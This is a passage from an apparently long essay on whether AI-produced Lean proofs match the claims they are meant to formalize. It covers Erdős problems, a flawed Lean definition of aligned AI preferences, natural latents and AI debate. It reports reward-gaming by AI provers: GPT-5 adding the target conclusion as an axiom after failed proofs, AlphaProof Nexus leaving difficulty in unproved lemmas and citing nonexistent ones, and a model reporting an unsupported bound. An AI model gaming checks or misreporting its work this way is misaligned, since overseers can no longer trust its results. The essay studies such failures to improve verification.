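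The value of s depends on what the errors do. An error that makes the statement false contributes nothing to s, since no proof exists. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every other error makes the statement so easy that the AI always proves it. Then s is just the share of errors that make the statement easier. With m = 5%, the share of proved statements that are wrong is:

| | 5% of errors make it easier | 20% | 50% |
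|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves 2% of faithful statements | 12% | 34% | 57% |
| AI proves 20% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| AI proves 90% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

The bottom row is Buzzard's case, in which the AI has a known proof to follow and nearly always succeeds if the statement is right. Finding a proof is then evidence that the statement is right, even if half of all errors make the theorem easier to prove. In the top row, a proof is evidence that the statement is wrong, even if only one error in 20 makes the theorem easier.

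In the audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 14 were unfaithful: four were unprovable, three were weaker than intended, and seven were different but no easier. If an AI proved all three weaker statements and two thirds of both the faithful statements and the seven different ones, roughly AlphaProof Nexus's score on this set, 12% of the statements it proved would be unfaithful, slightly less than the 14% in the whole set. If open problems had the same mix of errors, and the AI still proved every weaker statement but only 2% of the faithful and different ones, the figure would be 65%.

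The maintainers' experience with the whole collection fits this. They regularly run provers on it, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find misformalizations. They therefore check any result on an open conjecture manually.

A mistake that makes a formal statement too strong, such as dropping a hypothesis, makes it easier to refute, just as a mistake that makes it too weak makes it easier to prove. If an AI reports that it has refuted an alignment claim in Lean, the first thing to look for is a missing hypothesis. If it reports a proof, the first thing to look for is an extra hypothesis or a definition that requires too little.

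### Erdős problems with an easy version

Problem 124 concerns whole numbers d₁, …, dₖ, each at least 2, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dₖ − 1) is at least 1. In the version that Aristotle proved, every natural number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, cameronfreer points out that this version allows the power d⁰ = 1 from every base, while the conjecture that is still open does not.

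Those 1s make the problem easy. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order, starting with the k ones, and let x be any entry on the list. For each base d, the powers of d listed before x add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the first power of d not among them. Since D is at least x, all the entries before x add up to at least (x − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dₖ − 1)), which is at least x − 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if a list starts with 1 and the entries before each entry x add up to at least x − 1, every natural number is a sum of entries from the list.

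Without the 1s, the argument fails and the claim can be false. The bases 3 and 3 satisfy the condition, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but every sum of 3, 9, 27 and so on is a multiple of 3. The open version therefore needs a further hypothesis about common factors. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion until Aristotle solved it within hours.

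Whether the Lean statement was faithful depends on which text counts as the informal claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, told Lean users that the statement matched the problem as Erdős posed it in two problem collections in 1997. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li contains the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős may also have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it.

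The choice of a single word in a formal statement can also change how hard the problem is and what its answer is. The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it. This limit may not exist, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest value the share keeps approaching, and lower density, the lowest. Part (i) of Erdős Problem 741 starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density, and asks whether A can be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom report that AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, and that it remains open for lower density.

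DeepMind's experts checked that each of the nine Lean statements AlphaProof Nexus proved was faithful to its original conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four Erdős problems as unambiguously resolved. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and two of those remain open because the agent settled only two of three parts of one and a variant of the other. *Formal Conjectures* lists parts and variants of many problems separately, so a prover can prove only the easier ones. Saying "nine Erdős problems solved" therefore overstates what Lean has checked, even without any translation error.

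The usual remedy has been to ask someone what the problem meant and try again. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a problem from Ben Green's list for real-valued functions. Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, and the agent then proved that a candidate counterexample to the intended version works. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes a similar case in which an AI first solved one version of a problem, and people then directed it to the version that forum participants considered the actual problem.

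### What models do when no proof comes

In these cases the prover was given the easy version, but a model that controls the statement can also write an easy version itself. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in one of the two problem sets, uncertain. The model has to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion or its negation.

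The study found no systematic cheating when a model did everything in one pass. The model usually reported that it had no proof instead of forcing one, and 94 to 98% of its true-or-false answers were correct. The researchers also told models which answer to prove, trying both "true" and "false" for every problem. Few problems yielded proofs of both answers, and many of those problems had faulty premises or labels. The problems were fairly easy and the models could always give up, so there was little pressure to cheat.

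Splitting the task into two steps made things worse. The model first translated the problem, then was given its own translation and told not to change it. In that second step, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. More than half of these axioms were the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It mostly did this after its first attempts at a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but more of its translations were wrong from the start.

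One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the fact that those games were in Tokyo, which the problem doesn't state. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Comparing the code before and after the proof step reveals the axiom GPT-5 added, but it doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's error, because that proof matches its own translation. The AI judge missed DeepSeek-R1's error too.

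Kim and colleagues conclude that separating the two steps moves the unfaithfulness without removing it. Their setup probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that noticed a bad translation during the second step had no legitimate way to fix it. Both models are also more than a year old.

AlphaProof Nexus could not change the target theorem, and its failures looked different. It often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target in other words, and left that lemma unproved. Instructions not to do this didn't stop it. It also relied on lemmas that it described as known results but that did not exist. Neither kind of attempt could pass as a finished proof, because Lean reports every placeholder used in place of a proof. Fixing the statement therefore limits a model to shortcuts that Lean can detect, though it doesn't make the model more honest.

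### Who should write the statement

The riskiest arrangement is for one AI to write the statement, try to prove it, and rewrite it whenever the proof fails. Using the invented numbers again, suppose there is a 2% chance that the AI can prove the faithful statement, and that trying again doesn't change this. Each new version has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the AI can prove half of the wrong ones. If it writes up to 20 versions, the chance that at least one is wrong and provable is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. About 95% of the claims that end up with a proof then have a wrong statement, compared with 57% when the AI writes only one version. This can happen even if the AI rewords the statement at random, without trying to cheat. Anyone who presents an AI-written theorem should therefore say how many versions of the statement came before it.

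Fixing the statement before the search begins prevents this. For *GenLimitLib* (2026), a Lean library on the theory of language generation, the researchers first prepared the theorem in prose, a written proof and a faithful Lean statement. The AI then had 90 minutes to supply a Lean proof, and it could not weaken the conclusion or add assumptions. Adamczewski and Bloom also fixed their statements in advance and used the comparator to enforce this. An AI translated 18 of their conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each translation. Where a problem had several possible readings, he chose the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This counters provers' tendency to find the easy reading.

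A statement written before the proof is better still, because nobody can have adapted it to fit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, and people checked the counterexample against it. OpenAI took its Lean statement for Navier–Stokes from the same collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

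Some Lean users write their main theorem with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in it are random and not chosen by the AI. This removes the rewriting problem, but random mistakes alone are enough to produce the 57% in the first example. A human-written statement still needs tests and a second reader, especially if the proof is shorter than expected.

Having one AI write the statement and another prove it is a reasonable compromise if a person approves the statement in between. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini write the 492 statements about integer sequences that *OEIS Open* later reused. Before AlphaProof Nexus could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. People reviewed the successes and accepted 44 as correctly formalized and new. In *OpenFrontiers* (2026), AI agents did most of the work of writing and reviewing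 Lean statements. This saves more labor, but the reviewer may miss the same errors as the writer. A writer that was rewarded in training for statements that a prover can prove is also not really separate from the prover.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that a person should check the question and leave the answer to the verifier, since checking a translation takes much less work than checking a proof. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

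Other advocates of formal verification are more suspicious of the AI and recommend treating it like a coworker who will cheat if that gets the code accepted. They also point out that people often accidentally define a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial. They still want AI to write proofs, but they think the main bottleneck is finding out what people want from a system and checking that the specification matches it.

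*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a person can reliably check whether the statement is right. It calls proving a theorem a crisp task, because experts agree on what counts as success. Deciding what a result implies about alignment is a fuzzy task, and human judgment is systematically wrong on the hardest fuzzy tasks. Training an AI on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice. In the first example, a reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong statements, whatever their type, reduces the share of accepted statements that are wrong from 57% to 12%. If the AI has learned to avoid the errors that reviewers usually spot, and the reviewer catches only half of the errors it still makes, the share is 40%.

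Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to grow when AI agents both define a measure of alignment and optimize against it. An AI does nearly the same thing when it defines "aligned" in Lean and then looks for systems it can prove aligned.

Miranda's division of labor suits Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement that everyone understands. With an alignment theorem, it leaves the person with the hardest part of the work, which is checking the statement. The person should therefore settle the definitions before any proof search starts, and should count a proof as evidence that the definitions are right only if there was already good reason to think that the intended claim was true and that the prover could prove it.

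It also did no harm that mathematicians discovered the easy version of Problem 124 only after the announcement. The harder version was in print, experts were interested, and nothing depended on the answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to catch such a mistake in time, because developers could deploy a misaligned system based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone finds the error.

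## A published Lean definition of aligned preferences, checked line by line

Jingyuan Li, a finance researcher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, has published a Lean definition of an aligned AI. The definition is short enough to check completely and appears in a paper on rational choice, *From Axioms to Algorithms*, which RePEc lists as a 2025 working paper. *From Axioms to Algorithms* is mainly about a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it presents the definition as a foundation for alignment.

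Only an AI that doesn't care what happens can satisfy the definition as printed, and fixing that error exposes others. Li's paper doesn't report these errors, but anyone can derive them by hand from the printed code in a few steps. The code in the public repository that the paper links to may be different, so it is worth checking before using the definition.

### Lotteries and preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 30% chance of a bad one. Mixing two lotteries gives a third:

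```
mix(p, r, α) = α·p + (1 − α)·r
```

This means playing lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise.

An agent's preferences are a ranking of lotteries. The notation p ≿ q means that the agent considers p at least as good as q. If p ≿ q holds but q ≿ p doesn't, the agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written p ~ q. The theorem is about agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

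- **Completeness:** for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Continuity:** if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, the agent is indifferent between q and some mixture of p and r. In the Alignment Forum's summary of the axioms, Demski explains that some probability hits any point between two gambles.
- **Independence:** mixing p and q with the same lottery r, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

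Such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Each outcome x has a numerical utility u(x), and the expected utility EU(p) of a lottery p is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes. The agent considers p at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

Li's Lean code collects the axioms in a structure called PrefRel and builds the definition of an aligned AI on top of it. In ordinary notation, the relevant parts are:

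```
PrefRel: completeness, transitivity, independence, and
  continuity:          p ≿ q → q ≿ r → p ≻ r →
                       there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with
                       mix(p, r, α) ≻ q  and  q ≻ mix(p, r, β)

AlignedAIPreferences(isCatastrophic): PrefRel, and
  humanPrefs:          a relation between lotteries
  deferencePrinciple:  ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs(p, r) → humanPrefs(q, r)) → p ≿ q
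  safetyConstraint:    ∀ p x, isCatastrophic(x) → p(x) > 0 → ∃ q, q ≿ p
  utilityFn:           a utility function that represents ≿
```

### Continuity rules out every strict preference

The usual continuity axiom allows q to be as good as p or as bad as r, and requires only a mixture of p and r that the agent likes as much as q. Li's version also allows q to be as good as p, but requires a mixture strictly better than q. This is impossible when q is as good as p, because no mixture of p with something worse can be strictly better than p.

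To see the contradiction in full, suppose that the agent strictly prefers p to r, and set q = p.

1. By completeness, p ≿ p. The conditions of the continuity axiom are now p ≿ p, p ≿ r and p ≻ r, and all three hold.
2. By continuity, there is an α strictly between 0 and 1 such that mix(p, r, α) ≻ p.
3. By independence, the agent still prefers p to r after mixing both with p. With weight 1 − α on the original lotteries, this gives mix(p, p, 1 − α) ≻ mix(r, p, 1 − α). The left side is just p. The right side is (1 − α)·r + α·p, which is mix(p, r, α). So p ≻ mix(p, r, α).
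4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer any lottery to another, so by completeness it is indifferent between all of them. Total indifference satisfies PrefRel because the restrictive parts of the axioms apply only to strict preferences. An AI that satisfies AlignedAIPreferences must therefore give every outcome the same utility.

Li's paper proves step 3 as a general claim about mixtures. It also prints the usual continuity axiom next to the Lean version and calls the Lean version more precise, partly because it keeps α away from 0 and 1. But q = p needs α = 1. The paper's worked example doesn't expose this problem because its q is in the middle. In the example, p is a certain good outcome, r is a certain bad one, and q is a 60% chance of the good one. Mixtures with a 70% and a 50% chance lie on either side of q. If q were the certain good outcome,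 the better mixture would need a chance above 100%.

Lean accepts all of this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true for PrefRel, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all options, for which a utility of 0 everywhere works. Worse, someone could write a short proof, with no extra axiom, that an AI satisfying AlignedAIPreferences never strictly prefers a catastrophe to a good outcome. That would sound like a safety guarantee, but it would hold only because the AI never strictly prefers anything.

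Requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r fixes the axiom. Li's proof that some mixture is exactly as good as q then needs two extra cases, α = 1 when q ~ p and α = 0 when q ~ r, but the rest of the proof still works.

An older formalization in Isabelle avoids the problem in another way. Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, defines continuity as:

```
p ≿ q and q ≿ r → there is an α from 0 to 1, endpoints included, with mix(p, r, α) ~ q
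```

If q = p, then α = 1 works. If someone translated this version into Lean and compared it with Li's, they would find the mismatch. Given the other three axioms, Li's continuity implies Parsert's, but any agent with a strict preference and an ordinary utility function satisfies Parsert's and violates Li's. Li's version of the theorem is therefore weaker.

A simpler test would have exposed the error. An agent with utility 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one should satisfy PrefRel, but an attempt to prove this in Lean fails at continuity. Li's paper reports checking that preferences based on utility satisfy all the axioms, but the listing proves only independence. The Isabelle entry *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) states that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. Proving necessity requires proving continuity for every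 agent that maximizes expected utility, which is impossible with the faulty axiom.

The example has to involve a strict preference, because an indifferent agent satisfies the definition, just as the one-element group satisfied the faulty definition of polynomial growth.

### A safety constraint that excludes nothing

The field safetyConstraint requires that for every lottery p that gives a catastrophic outcome positive probability, there is a lottery q with q ≿ p. But q can be p itself, since every lottery is at least as good as itself. The constraint therefore follows from completeness and rules out no AI, not even one that ranks catastrophes highest.

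A reviewer could discover this by deleting the constraint and asking a prover to derive it from the remaining fields, which takes one line.

The obvious repair is to require q ≻ p, so that the AI strictly prefers something to any lottery that risks a catastrophe. This is still too weak. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an AI assigns them these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| trivial | 1 |
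| catastrophe | 0.9 |
| good | 0 |

If the catastrophe has probability c > 0 under p, the expected utility of p is at most 0.9c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.1c, which is less than 1. The AI therefore strictly prefers the trivial outcome to p and satisfies the repaired constraint. But if it has to choose between the catastrophe and the good outcome, it chooses the catastrophe.

The repaired constraint only means that no catastrophe is among the AI's favorite outcomes. That offers little protection, since those outcomes may not be available when the AI has to choose.

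A better rule would rank every catastrophe below every other outcome, but an AI that followed it could still choose to risk catastrophe, which the AI described in Li's appendix avoids. Suppose the utilities are 1 for the good outcome, 0.9 for the trivial one and 0 for the catastrophe. A gamble with a 95% chance of the good outcome and a 5% chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of 0.95, so the AI prefers it to the trivial outcome.

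Changing the numbers can't remove all such gambles. If the AI prefers good to trivial and trivial to catastrophe, then under the repaired continuity axiom it must also prefer some mixture of good and catastrophe to trivial. So an AI that prefers one safe outcome to another can't satisfy the axioms and also refuse every risk of catastrophe.

A definition can still limit the risk the AI accepts. With utilities of 1 for good, 0 for trivial and −999 for catastrophe, the AI accepts the gamble only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. Somebody has to choose that limit. It is part of what the informal claim means, but the code as printed provides no way to specify it.

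### Deference in reverse

Li's appendix explains the deference principle in prose. If people prefer p to every lottery to which they prefer q, the AI should prefer p to q. That is a roundabout way to say that the AI should follow people when they rank p at least as high as q. The Lean code has p and q the other way round in the condition:

```
appendix:  (∀ r, humanPrefs(q, r) → humanPrefs(p, r)) → p ≿ q
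Lean code: (∀ r, humanPrefs(p, r) → humanPrefs(q, r)) → p ≿ q
```

An example with one good and one bad outcome shows the effect. Suppose people consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever its chance of the good outcome is at least as high. Let p be the certain bad outcome and q the certain good one. The condition in the Lean code is that, for every lottery r, if people consider p at least as good as r, they also consider q at least as good as r. This holds because people consider q at least as good as every lottery. So the AI must satisfy p ≿ q, which means it considers the bad outcome at least as good as the good one.

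If p is instead the good outcome and q the bad one, the condition fails, because people consider p but not q at least as good as a 50% chance of the good outcome. The code therefore never requires the AI to consider the good outcome at least as good as the bad one. The AI has to be indifferent or want the opposite of what people want.

Back-translation would probably have caught this if a reviewer had compared the result with the appendix. The comment beside the code doesn't help, because it mentions only respect for clear human preferences. A more reliable test is to try to prove that the AI prefers the good outcome when people do, which should follow from the definition. A prover can refute this with the two-outcome example, once the continuity axiom permits strict preferences.

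The faulty continuity axiom hides the reversal, because an indifferent AI satisfies the deference principle in either direction. The errors interact in other ways too. The next table shows which AIs satisfy the definition when there are two outcomes, a good one that people prefer and a bad one that counts as a catastrophe. "Safety" stands for the constraint with q ≻ p.

| Parts repaired | AI that prefers good | Indifferent AI | AI that prefers bad |
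|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | no |
| continuity | no | yes | yes |
| continuity and safety | no | no | no |
| continuity and deference | yes | yes | no |
| all three | yes | no | no |

Repairing only continuity makes the definition more dangerous, because it then accepts an AI that prefers the bad outcome and still rejects the one that agrees with people. If the safety constraint is then strengthened too, no AI satisfies the definition, and every theorem about aligned AIs becomes vacuous. A reviewer should therefore rerun every test after each repair.

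The last row looks right, but two problems remain. One arises when nobody has compared a new outcome z with anything, so that humanPrefs(z, r) is false for every r. Even in the appendix's direction, the condition for p ≿ z then holds for every lottery p, because there is nothing to check. The AI must therefore consider every lottery at least as good as z. For example, if z is a cure that nobody has thought of yet, the AI must rank it no higher than a catastrophe.

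The other problem is that the definition allows an AI's preferences to be compared with themselves. The set of catastrophic outcomes is a parameter of the definition, so a theorem has to specify it from outside, but humanPrefs is a field that the person certifying an AI fills in. That person can enter the AI's own preferences as the human ones. The corrected principle then holds for any AI, because its condition is that p ≿ r whenever q ≿ r, and setting r = q gives p ≿ q.

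Making humanPrefs a parameter prevents this, because whoever states the theorem must then say whose preferences it is about. Reading the definition is the best way to find this error, since a test with fixed human preferences, like the one in the table, won't reveal it.

### A false axiom about reward learning

Another listing in the paper concerns reward learning, in which an AI infers from people's choices what they value. A dataset is a list of pairs (p, q), each recording that someone preferred p to q. A reward model contains a utility function and a preference relation. The code then defines three conditions and states a result:

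```
coverage:     the dataset contains at least one pair
consistency:  no pair appears in both orders
fit:          pref(p, q) holds for every pair (p, q) in the dataset
axiom:        coverage → consistency → fit → pref is complete and transitive
```

The paper says in its main text that it proves completeness and transitivity for learned reward models, but its appendix correctly says that the listing assumes them as an axiom. That axiom would appear in Lean's list of axioms for any theorem that uses the result.

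If the model's preferences always came from its utility function, no axiom would be necessary. Comparisons between real numbers are complete and transitive, so a proof takes a few lines and needs neither coverage nor consistency nor fit. But in the listing, comparing expected utilities is only the default value of pref. Lean lets anyone who builds a reward model replace a default value, and this makes the axiom false:

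1. Take two different lotteries, A and B, and a dataset with the single pair (A, B). It satisfies coverage and consistency.
2. Build a reward model in which pref holds for (A, B) and for no other pair. It fits the dataset.
3. By the axiom, pref is complete, so pref(A, A) must hold. But pref holds only for (A, B), which is a contradiction.

Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, so with this axiom it would accept a proof that a given AI is aligned and also a proof that it isn't. A reviewer can see from the list of axioms that an assumption exists, but has to try to refute it to find out that it is false.

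The three conditions are also much weaker than their names suggest. A single pair satisfies coverage, even if there are a million outcomes. According to a comment, consistency excludes cycles, but a dataset that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A passes. A model that assigns utility 0 to every outcome has learned nothing, yet it fits every dataset, because the comparison is ≥ and all expected utilities are 0. A reviewer can find all these weaknesses by writing down a dataset or a model that should fail and checking whether it does.

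Another listing, on safe exploration, has the same weakness as humanPrefs. An exploration policy counts as safe if every action it might take has a safety value at or above a threshold. Whoever builds the policy supplies both the safety values and the threshold, so setting them all to 0 makes any policy count as safe. The accompanying lemma is that the policy's preferences are complete and transitive, and its proof just cites a field in which the builder already supplied that fact. The term "bounded regret" is in the listing's title, but the code doesn't define regret.

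### A utility function that is always zero

The paper also includes code meant to work out an agent's utilities from its answers to questions about lotteries, but the function that should construct the utilities returns 0 for every outcome. A comment marks the function as a placeholder.

The sample agent chooses between four technology stocks. It returns "true" whenever it is asked whether one lottery is at least as good as another. A comment describes this as always preferring the first option, but the agent also returns "true" when the options are swapped, so it is indifferent between all lotteries. Li's code declares as an axiom that this agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent does satisfy them, even in their faulty version, and Lean could have proved it.

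Next to a disabled command, the listing gives example utilities of 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google. The printed code can't produce these numbers because it returns 0 for each stock, which Lean can prove by unfolding the definitions.

Testing the function on an agent with a strict preference would have exposed the placeholder, but a formal proof of correctness would not. A reviewer might ask a prover to show that the function returns a correct utility function for every agent that satisfies PrefRel. Under the printed continuity axiom, every such agent is indifferent, so 0 is always correct and the proof succeeds, but the same proof fails after the repair.

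### Assumptions in a later paper

Li handles assumptions more carefully in later work. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) formalizes results about preferences whose utility is a sum of separate parts. It does not correct the 2025 definition. Its code declares no axioms of its own. Any step the code doesn't prove appears as a named hypothesis in the theorem, and dedicated files print the axioms behind each main result.

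One definition in the same project required the difference in utility between two fixed options to equal any prescribed amount, which is impossible. Li and colleagues noticed this when they tried the definition on a model with only two parts, and they corrected it by letting the options vary. Testing the 2025 continuity axiom on a similarly simple model would have exposed its flaw.

They also warn that a theorem with a clean list of axioms can still have assumptions. If Li had written the false axiom about reward learning as a hypothesis, it would have disappeared from the list and could no longer have let Lean prove a contradiction. But with two or more outcomes the hypothesis is false, so every theorem that assumed it would have been vacuous.

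## Two alignment theorems whose Lean statements people checked

Li's definition of an aligned AI would have failed several simple tests. People checked two other alignment results in Lean more closely. One is a 2026 theorem about natural latents, which AI proved and a person had separately formalized. The other is a 2023 theorem about AI debate, which one of its authors formalized himself.

### What a natural latent is

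John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents that model the same data must arrive at matching concepts. If an AI's concepts match ours, it should be easier to tell the AI what we want. They propose natural latents as such concepts.

A latent is a variable that isn't observed directly but helps explain what is. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the bias of a die as its example. Suppose someone rolls the die many times and splits the rolls into two batches, X and Y. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from seeing the other, a property called mediation. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias well, which is called redundancy.

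Redundancy comes in two versions. A stochastic natural latent may contain randomness of its own, as long as someone who has seen X learns nothing more about the latent from Y, and vice versa. A deterministic natural latent must be determined by X alone and by Y alone.

For example, suppose X and Y both record the same coin toss, along with unrelated noise, and the latent consists of that toss and the toss of a second coin that affects nothing else. This latent meets the stochastic condition but not the deterministic one, because neither X nor Y contains any information about the second coin. The first toss alone meets both conditions.

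Deterministic latents are more useful because they are approximately unique up to relabeling, so two agents that each find one have found roughly the same thing. Stochastic latents are easier to find. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

"Nearly as good" needs a measure of error. H(Γ | X) is the uncertainty about Γ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X. I(X; Y | Λ) is the number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other to someone who already knows Λ. The errors are:

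```
stochastic error of Λ:      I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X)
deterministic error of Γ:   I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y)
```

In both lines the first term measures failure of mediation and the other two measure failure of redundancy. The theorem is:

```
There is a number C such that, for every joint distribution of finite X and Y,
there is a function Γ of X and Y such that, for every latent Λ,
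    deterministic error of Γ ≤ C × stochastic error of Λ
```

As with the deadline k in the off-button claim, the position of C in the statement matters. The difficulty is finding one C that works for every distribution. If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would be nearly trivial. When the smallest possible stochastic error is above zero, a large enough C always exists. When a latent has an error of exactly zero, it consists of a deterministic latent plus noise, and dropping the noise gives Γ.

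The order of Γ and Λ, by contrast, makes no difference. Γ can group the values of given finite X and Y in only finitely many ways, so the best Γ works for every Λ.

### A failed proof and a proof nobody had read

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof and worked on the problem for four months. In August 2025 they published their own proof, with C = 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and they rewrote a paper, *Natural Latents*, around the result. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof hoping to improve the bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and nobody managed to repair it.

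On August 11, 2026, Lorell announced a Lean proof with C = 1771 that took about a month of work with language models. He had not gone through the proof carefully and did not want to make anyone read a prose version. Wentworth had not looked at it. He gave about an 80% chance that this result and another recent one, a counterexample to a related conjecture, were both correct.

Another person's attempt shows why a prose proof by AI would have convinced few people. Claude Fable had reported a similar bound after two weeks of prompting. When the user asked it to formalize the result, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times. After another week the user gave up, unsure how much of the result was real.

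Lean accepted Lorell's proof, but that didn't show that the formal statement matched the conjecture. One reader had two AI models check the match, and they approved it. Another warned that an AI reviewer might miss a trick simply because reading AI-written text puts it in the same frame of mind as the writer. A third thought it plausible that the AI had proved something other than what Lorell intended, since that happens even with short, readable proofs.

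The best answer came from a researcher who had formalized the same conjecture without AI before the announcement. A short additional proof derived the researcher's version from Lorell's, and the comparator accepted the result. Anyone who relies on the researcher's version therefore doesn't need to check the AI's definitions.

The two versions could still share a misunderstanding, but this is unlikely here because the conjecture had been public for over a year and the errors are sums of standard quantities from information theory.

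### A nearby statement that is false

One reader disliked that the theorem adds up the errors, because a Γ that mediates much worse than Λ can make up for it with better redundancy. The reader preferred a version in which Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ and have a redundancy error at most a constant times that of Λ. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version.

Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y equal X except for a random 11% of the time. Here are three latents and their errors in bits:

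| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X with probability 1%, otherwise blank | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The last latent is stochastic, and the other two are deterministic. The constant latent mediates slightly worse than the stochastic latent, so the proposed version excludes that latent. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.50, which is 100 times that of the stochastic latent. Lowering the 1% probability makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant factor works. The example does not contradict the theorem that Lorell announced, because all three sums are equal.

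The reader agreed that the proposed version was false and began looking for a weaker one. "A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one" fairly describes both the theorem and the false version, so anyone using the result has to know how it combines the errors.

### Better constants and two slips

Others soon lowered the constant C to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually below 7, which is better than the 9 in the failed proof. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a best possible C of about 1.838, but a separate Lean project then proved that C must be at least 1.948, and a later lower bound is above 2.

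A lower bound also checks the definitions. If a mistake had made the deterministic error always zero, every C would work, so nobody could prove a lower bound. This check is valid only if both projects define the errors the same way.

The first improvement's headline bound was 698, but the project's two main exported theorems still had 1771. Lean had accepted a proof of 698 only for an internal quantity. Claude Opus 5 noticed the mismatch after rebuilding the whole project and confirming that it had no placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Those checks would have passed with any constant in the theorem. Running the comparator on a statement with 698 would have revealed the problem immediately.

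The other slip was in an extension from two observed variables to any number. GPT-5.6 did most of the proving. The person directing it read the statements and definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the proof covered weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones.

A weak latent can be recovered from all the variables but any one, and a strong latent from any single variable. For example, the variables could be two fair coin tosses and a third that records whether they match. The pair of tosses is then a weak latent but not a strong one, because any two of the three variables determine it and no single variable does. The theorem for weak latents has a weaker assumption about the stochastic latent and a weaker conclusion about the deterministic one, so it does not directly imply the theorem for strong latents.

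With only two variables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing, so the mistake could not have shown up in the original theorem. The project now has bounds for both kinds and for every case in between.

### The debate theorem

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over a claim in front of a judge who could not settle it alone. The hope is that honest arguments win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version of this for long procedures that rely on human judgment.

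Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step asks whether a given study has a clear flaw. People disagree about such things, so the paper treats the answer as random, with "yes" having a probability of, say, 3/4. The question is whether the whole procedure would probably end in "yes". In the Lean code the debaters are called Alice and Bob, and the judge is called Vera:

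1. Alice, who argues for "yes", states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. Bob accepts this probability or objects to it.
3. If he accepts, a random draw with Alice's probability fixes the answer, and the debate moves to the next step.
4. If he objects, Vera puts this one question to human raters many times. Alice wins if her probability is close to the share of raters who say yes, and otherwise Bob wins.
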